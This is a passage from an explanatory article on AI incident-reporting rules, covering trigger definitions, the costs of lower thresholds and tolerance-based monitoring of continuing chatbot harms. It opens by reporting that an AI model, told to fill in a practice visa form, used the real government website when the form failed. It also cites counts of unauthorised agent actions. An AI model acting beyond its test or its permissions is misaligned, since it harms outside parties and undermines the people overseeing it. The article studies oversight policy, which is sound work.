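In both the visa case and the break-in, a model that was supposed to stay inside a test acted outside it. Anthropic had told its model to fill in a practice visa form, and when that form failed to load, the model found the real website and used it. Someone could argue that the state doesn't need to hear about the visa applications or the police tip, because the US government processed none of the applications and the tip ended up in a spam filter. But the behavior in the visa case could do more harm on another real website, such as a bank's.

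The federal definition of a control incident seems to cover the visa applications, as Hoefer observes. But the agencies published the definition days after Anthropic disclosed the applications, so a fair test of it needs later cases.

Controls can also be fitted too closely to past incidents. One of the October practices is to check that strengthened controls would have caught an incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. This is worth doing because a control that fails the replay is inadequate, but one that passes may block only the exact route the agent took last time. A stricter check would replay incidents from other companies or change the agent's route.

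If a trigger catches all ten held-back incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 69%. Once the drafters have used those ten to improve the wording, they need new incidents for the next test.

### What a lower threshold costs

A broader definition means more reports to follow up. TechRadar reported that four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party. At that rate, the companies would disclose about 90 cases a year, of which about 45 would reach an outside party.

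The remaining figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose a rule covering near misses would bring the total to 2,000 reports, and an official needs two days to follow up each report, at $700 a day.

| What companies must report | Reports a year | Dangerous events among them | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions that affect outsiders | 45 | 8 | $63,000 |
| All unauthorised actions | 90 | 10 | $126,000 |
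| Near misses as well | 2,000 | 15 | $2.8 million |

Moving from the first rule to the second costs about $31,500 for each extra dangerous event reported. Adding near misses costs about $535,000 for each. Even the higher cost could be worth paying. If each of those extra reports had a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, it would save $1 million on average.

The greater problem may be that officials miss more dangerous events when they have more reports to read. With 90 reports, they might recognise all ten dangerous events. If they had 2,000 reports covering 15 dangerous events and overlooked 40% of those events, they would act on only nine. The state would have spent over 20 times as much and caught one fewer event.

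For near misses, the federal agencies instead invite voluntary reports. This limits the number of reports, but it lets companies choose which near misses to report. A state could also require a short standard form for every near miss and investigate only a random sample, plus any type that suddenly became more common.

### Acting on a change in the rate

Lowering a threshold doesn't help with harms that never stop, which Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions. Their main example is psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found a severe potential to disempower users in fewer than one in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but there was no particular day when an incident began.

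Under the proposed tolerance-based monitoring, a company would track the rate of a continuing harm and report abnormal changes. This approach has precedents in banking. Financial firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to their services becomes intolerable.

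Suppose a company checks a random million users each week and finds signs of a mental health crisis in an average of 700. If the cases are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 26 (the square root of 700). The company could agree to report any week with 780 or more cases, which is about three standard deviations above the average. If the underlying rate doesn't change, chance alone would trigger a report about once a decade.

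A fixed baseline makes slow growth easier to detect. If the true rate grew by 1% a week, the expected count would pass 780 in the eleventh week. But if the company compared each week with the average of the previous four, the measured increase would be only about 2.5% and would rarely trigger a report, even though the rate would be 68% higher after a year.

A trigger based on change also misses harm that was too high from the start. If 700 cases in a million is already too many, a company could stay at 700 for years without reporting anything. A regulator would therefore also need an absolute limit, which is closer to the Bank of England's approach.

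The main objection is that AI companies have not agreed on which categories to count. OpenAI's figures on mental health risk and Anthropic's on "disempowerment potential" overlap, but nobody can add them together or compare them. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident". Banks had the same problem. Under the international rules known as Basel II, monitoring against tolerances became possible only once banks agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently.

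Data is another obstacle, because only the companies hold it and they have published occasional studies instead of continuous figures. Gomez and colleagues would therefore standardise the categories first, then require continuous monitoring, and set tolerances last. They warn that otherwise each company will choose its own baseline.

The industry may take years to agree on shared categories, but a regulator could start by comparing one company's figures with its own earlier ones, which doesn't require them. The regulator would have to keep the definition and the software that applies it the same from one period to the next. Otherwise, the company could lower its rate just by changing how it counts.
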